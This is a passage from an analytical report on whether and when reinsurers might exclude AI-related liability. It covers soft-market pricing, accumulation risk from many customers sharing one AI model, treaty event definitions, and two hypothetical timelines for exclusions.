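Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, forecasts reinsurance price cuts of 10 percent or more. Beinsure's *J.P. Morgan forecasts 20% drop in property cat reinsurance rates* reports that the bank expects property catastrophe rates to fall by 10 to 20 percent. Lloyd's prices had already fallen 6.7 percent in the first half of 2026, the largest reduction since 2015, according to Lloyd's Market Association's *Finance, Actuarial and Exposure Management Update, Q3 2026* (2026).

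For exclusions, terms matter more than prices. In *Viewpoint*, an S&P Global Ratings analysis, Bender (2026) expects prices to stay under pressure through 2027 and reinsurers to face growing pressure to loosen terms and conditions. A reinsurer that sought a new AI exclusion would be asking customers to accept tighter terms while its competitors offered looser ones.

The model used earlier shows how a soft market can delay an exclusion. An insurer excludes a peril when expected claims plus the cost of capital exceed the profit it would lose to rivals. Suppose it expects $3 million a year in AI claims and holds $100 million of capital against them. In an ordinary market, capital costs 8 percent, so the cover costs $11 million a year. Excluding AI would lose the insurer $8 million in profit, so it adds the exclusion. In a soft market, capital costs 5 percent and the cover costs $8 million, while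 an exclusion would lose $12 million in profit. The insurer therefore keeps the cover, even though it still expects $3 million in claims. If its customers use AI for more of their work in the meantime, expected claims will grow.

Howden Re nonetheless calls 1 January 2027 a "natural pivot point" because it expects more insurers to introduce exclusions for generative and agentic AI in general liability policies. It also says most of the movement so far has been in excess and surplus lines. Brokers can push back hard in this market, so exclusions will probably become more common at that date without becoming standard. Even a large increase would show only how insurers treat their customers, and reinsurers may or may not follow.

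Because the market is soft, reinsurers that added AI exclusions to their treaties in January 2027 would be risking business they badly want, which would be unusually strong evidence of alarm. If they don't add them, we learn little about how dangerous they think AI is. Plentiful capital doesn't guarantee that they will hold back, since they had raised new capital before they excluded terrorism and were well capitalised when they excluded disease.

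### Counting exposure to one model

Reinsurers will probably need an estimate of what one AI failure could cost before they exclude AI without a loss to prompt them. Such estimates are at an early stage. Liability and cyber losses in general are hard to estimate, as Joseph Harrison, an exposure manager at the firm Allphins, explains in Intelligent Insurer's *Hidden accumulation is reshaping casualty and cyber underwriting*. A property catastrophe has known locations and a defined physical event, whereas a liability or cyber loss can spread through business and technology links that are hard to map. Checking whether the same company appears twice in a portfolio misses most of these links. Harrison sees reinsurers starting to test what a new liability or cyber treaty would add to their exposure before they sign it.

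Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses and learns that 6,000 of them rely on the same AI model. If a faulty update leads 2 percent of those 6,000 to file claims averaging $400,000 each, the insurer pays $48 million on 120 claims. At 20 percent, it pays $480 million. The insurer can ask its customers which model they use, but it has no past loss from which to estimate the percentage that would file claims.

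How much the reinsurer pays depends on what counts as an event. If a treaty covers losses above $10 million from any one event, the reinsurer pays $38 million if the 120 claims count as one event and nothing if each claim is a separate event. In August 2026 the LMA published model language for casualty clash reinsurance, which pays when one event produces claims under several liability policies (Lloyd’s Market Association's *Casualty Clash Excess of Loss Reinsurance Agreement Language Published* (2026)). Changes to event definitions in treaties like these could remove much of the cover for an AI catastrophe without any AI exclusion. Marsh Re advises insurers to check that the event definitions in their cyber treaties fit how an outbreak would spread.

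Raphael Troitzsch of the Boston Consulting Group argues in Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility* that insurers need not wait for years of claims before offering cover. He recommends starting with specific perils and fixed limits, then widening the cover as data arrive, and says accumulation is "manageable if you can surface it". That is too optimistic for a catastrophe. An insurer can identify the 6,000 customers and still not know whether to expect losses of $48 million or $480 million, though it could at least cap its total payout for one model failure.

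Lloyd's may soon require syndicates to estimate their losses from the failure of a shared AI model. It sets "realistic disaster scenarios", standard events for which syndicates estimate their losses, and Insurance Times reported that it planned to replace one of the cyber scenarios by about the end of 2026. A market working group is also developing scenarios for liability insurance. If either exercise includes a shared-model failure, syndicates will no longer count zero capital against it. Turk has warned that, without a history of catastrophic losses, the assumptions behind such estimates are "widely open to interpretation".

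### Two scenarios

The earlier cases give rough timings for two ways in which AI cover could reach general exclusion.

In one hypothetical scenario, a faulty model update causes $30 billion of insured losses on 15 June 2027, and investigators identify the model within days. In another, there is no large loss, but most reinsurers exclude AI from liability treaties on 1 January 2028, perhaps because of a new accumulation estimate or pressure from an insurance supervisor.

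| Signal | Loss on 15 June 2027 | No loss, treaty exclusion on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and limits of stand-alone cover | Within days | Early 2028, as customers look for replacements |
| Treaty exclusions | Patchy on 1 July 2027, general on 1 January 2028 | Draft clauses in autumn 2027, then the exclusion itself |
| Optional clauses becoming standard | Surplus lines from July 2027, other policies during 2028 | From about March 2028 |
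| Clauses triggered by event size | Autumn 2027, if regulators resist a total exclusion | Later in 2028, if at all |
| Supervisor's order | Late 2027 or 2028 | Possibly during 2027, as a cause of the exclusion |
| Backstop bill with government support | September 2027 | Probably none |
| Pool | 2028 or later | 2028 or later, if customers press for one |

The lowest-ranked signal, specialist insurers refusing to quote or raising prices, would appear first after the loss. They can act the same week because they need nobody's permission to refuse a new customer. This alone would prove little, but a sudden drop in capacity with a known cause would be hard to mistake for ordinary price movement.

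The 1 July treaty renewals would come only 16 days after the loss, when reinsurers would already have agreed most of the terms. AI exclusions would probably appear mainly in programmes that insurers placed late, as disease exclusions did on 1 April 2020. London's drafters produced a disease clause two weeks after the pandemic declaration, and at the same speed they would produce an AI clause by 29 June. If ISO moved as fast as it did in 2001, it would file an AI exclusion for property policies by 12 August. Liability insurers could move sooner by using the exclusion forms that states have already approved.

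If Congress followed its 2001–02 timetable, the House of Representatives would pass a backstop on 2 September 2027 and the president would sign one on 29 August 2028. Businesses might have neither private cover nor public support for almost eight months after the January 2028 renewals. Congress might act faster with the terrorism programme as a model, or more slowly if its members disagreed about rescuing AI companies.

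Plentiful capital might soften the withdrawal, but it would not help reinsurers estimate how large the next AI loss might be. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's third-quarter update, risk officers at Lloyd's who reviewed a recent PRA stress test noted that, after several profitable years, syndicates could largely rebuild their capital from existing surpluses. They doubted that this would hold at another point in the market cycle.

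If there were no major loss, treaty wording would give the first strong signal. Weaker hints would come in September and October 2027, when reinsurers meet their customers in Monte Carlo and Baden-Baden. A model clause for treaties might follow. Brokers' reports in the first days of January 2028 would show whether reinsurers had insisted on exclusions. Insurers with approved forms would have to give many customers 30 to 60 days' notice, so most of the new exclusions would start to appear around March.

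If a bad hurricane season had used up reinsurers' capital, they might be tightening their terms on many perils at once, and an AI exclusion introduced on 1 January would be weaker evidence that they had learned anything about AI. The exclusion also might not last. If capital returned and reinsurers began dropping it on 1 July 2028 to win American business, insurers would have little reason to keep it in their own policies.
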